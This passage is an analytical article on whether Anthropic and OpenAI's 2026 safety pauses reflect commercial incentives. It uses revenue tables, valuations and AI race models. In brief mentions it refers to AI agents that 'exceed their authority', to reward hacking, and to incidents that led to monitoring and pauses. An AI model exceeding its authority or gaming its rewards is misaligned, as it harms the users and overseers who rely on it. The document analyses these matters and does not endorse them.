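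Anthropic reported in August that some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing. A lab needs researchers as well as customers, so dissatisfied staff can also put pressure on it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives," but one resignation is weak evidence of how many employees would leave a lab that moved too fast.

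Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with Amodei. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Zuckerberg thinks labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure their models are safe. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Both men's views fit their companies' interests, since a slowdown would help a leading lab such as Anthropic keep its position and make it harder for Meta to catch up. Either man could still be right, but their public statements are weak evidence of what they would do if a slowdown reduced their companies' market share.

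Admitting evaluators is a fairly small commitment, but it could help labs notice sooner when a rival speeds up, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. METR's study of Anthropic shows the limits of such access, because Anthropic decided what the public, and therefore its rivals, could read.

US President Donald Trump rejected new rules and called the fears about AI "a hoax." But on September 29, his administration and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

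Anthropic has not promised to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from its share offering document that it will admit the evaluators but wants the rest of the plan to apply to the whole industry. According to Yeni Şafak, the same document warns investors that Anthropic's safety measures might let less cautious competitors improve their models faster. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the race models also predict this one.

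### What happened to sales

If customers punished unsafe labs, Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales should have suffered after July. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, but only by 45% from the second to the third, according to Yeni Şafak. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts its revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion. Together, these numbers imply the following:

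| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's approximate revenue | Increase from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Not calculated |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $5.2 billion |

Anthropic kept growing, though more slowly, in the quarter when it disclosed its incidents. Price competition is a more obvious explanation for the slowdown than the incidents are. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Customers who chose these models seem to have wanted lower prices rather than safer models. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customer spending on the platform.

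Investors' reaction is also hard to link to safety. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in October, but the peak came two weeks after it disclosed the break-ins. Slower growth and falling prices worried investors as well. Anthropic did cite the incidents in its offering document as an example of the risks of autonomous AI.

OpenAI had the more serious incident, and its sales don't appear to have fallen either. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $40 billion. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Such a large jump in six weeks suggests that the two reports may have measured different things, so the figures shouldn't be used to calculate a growth rate. But they give no sign that customers left in large numbers.

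This weakens the idea that the labs paused because customers were already leaving. But they may have feared that a second, worse incident would drive customers away or bring tougher regulation. The pauses may also have reassured some customers who would otherwise have left, which company-wide revenue can't show.

### Fear of another failure or of losing ground

One explanation for the pauses is that caution makes commercial sense after a visible failure. The labs learned from the incidents that harm was more likely than they had assumed and that they would bear more of the loss through investigations, publicity and cleanup, so both p and s rose in the condition for keeping a check. OpenAI's responses fit this explanation well, because the company paused the kind of work that had gone wrong, strengthened the relevant safeguards and then resumed.

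Another explanation is that companies stay cautious only while their rivals don't gain from it. Anthropic's conditional pledge and its refusal to slow down unilaterally are direct evidence for this. Both companies were also repairing their systems in August, so neither was losing ground to an unrestrained main rival.

The short pauses, of a few weeks, don't show whether a lab only wanted to repair a flaw or whether competition kept it from stopping for longer. The calls for a coordinated slowdown are also ambiguous. A lab can safely endorse an agreement that it doesn't expect its rivals to accept, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm can also sincerely prefer pacing together to racing and still refuse to slow down alone.

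OpenAI's behavior in September fits less well with the idea that rivals' gains quickly end a pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause, and OpenAI did not resume until October. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though a competitor had just released a new model. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers earlier in September, so it still had a strong product to sell. Its caution also had a commercial purpose, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority.

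Neither explanation fully accounts for Anthropic's precautions in February and April. No public failure had forced the company to act, and other labs kept competing while its engineers put off new features. Anthropic may have expected reward hacking and weak security to do it more harm later. Its managers may also have cared about the danger regardless of its effect on the company, a motive that neither explanation includes.

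A much longer pause would be a better test, because it would put more revenue at risk. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Such a business could lose many of its customers if it went six months without a new model, while a two-week pause in training barely affects it.

Long-term contracts for computing power make it more expensive to pause training. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month to rent computing power from SpaceXAI, the rival developer also known as xAI, once all of it is available. If a pause left all of it idle for two weeks, Anthropic would waste about $1.4 billion. It could use some of the equipment to serve customers during the pause, which would reduce the loss.

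A rival that left out monitoring like OpenAI's could spend less on computing or train more with the same chips. If OpenAI kept paying the extra 20% for monitoring while such a rival gained customers, that would be stronger evidence of lasting restraint than an 11-day pause.
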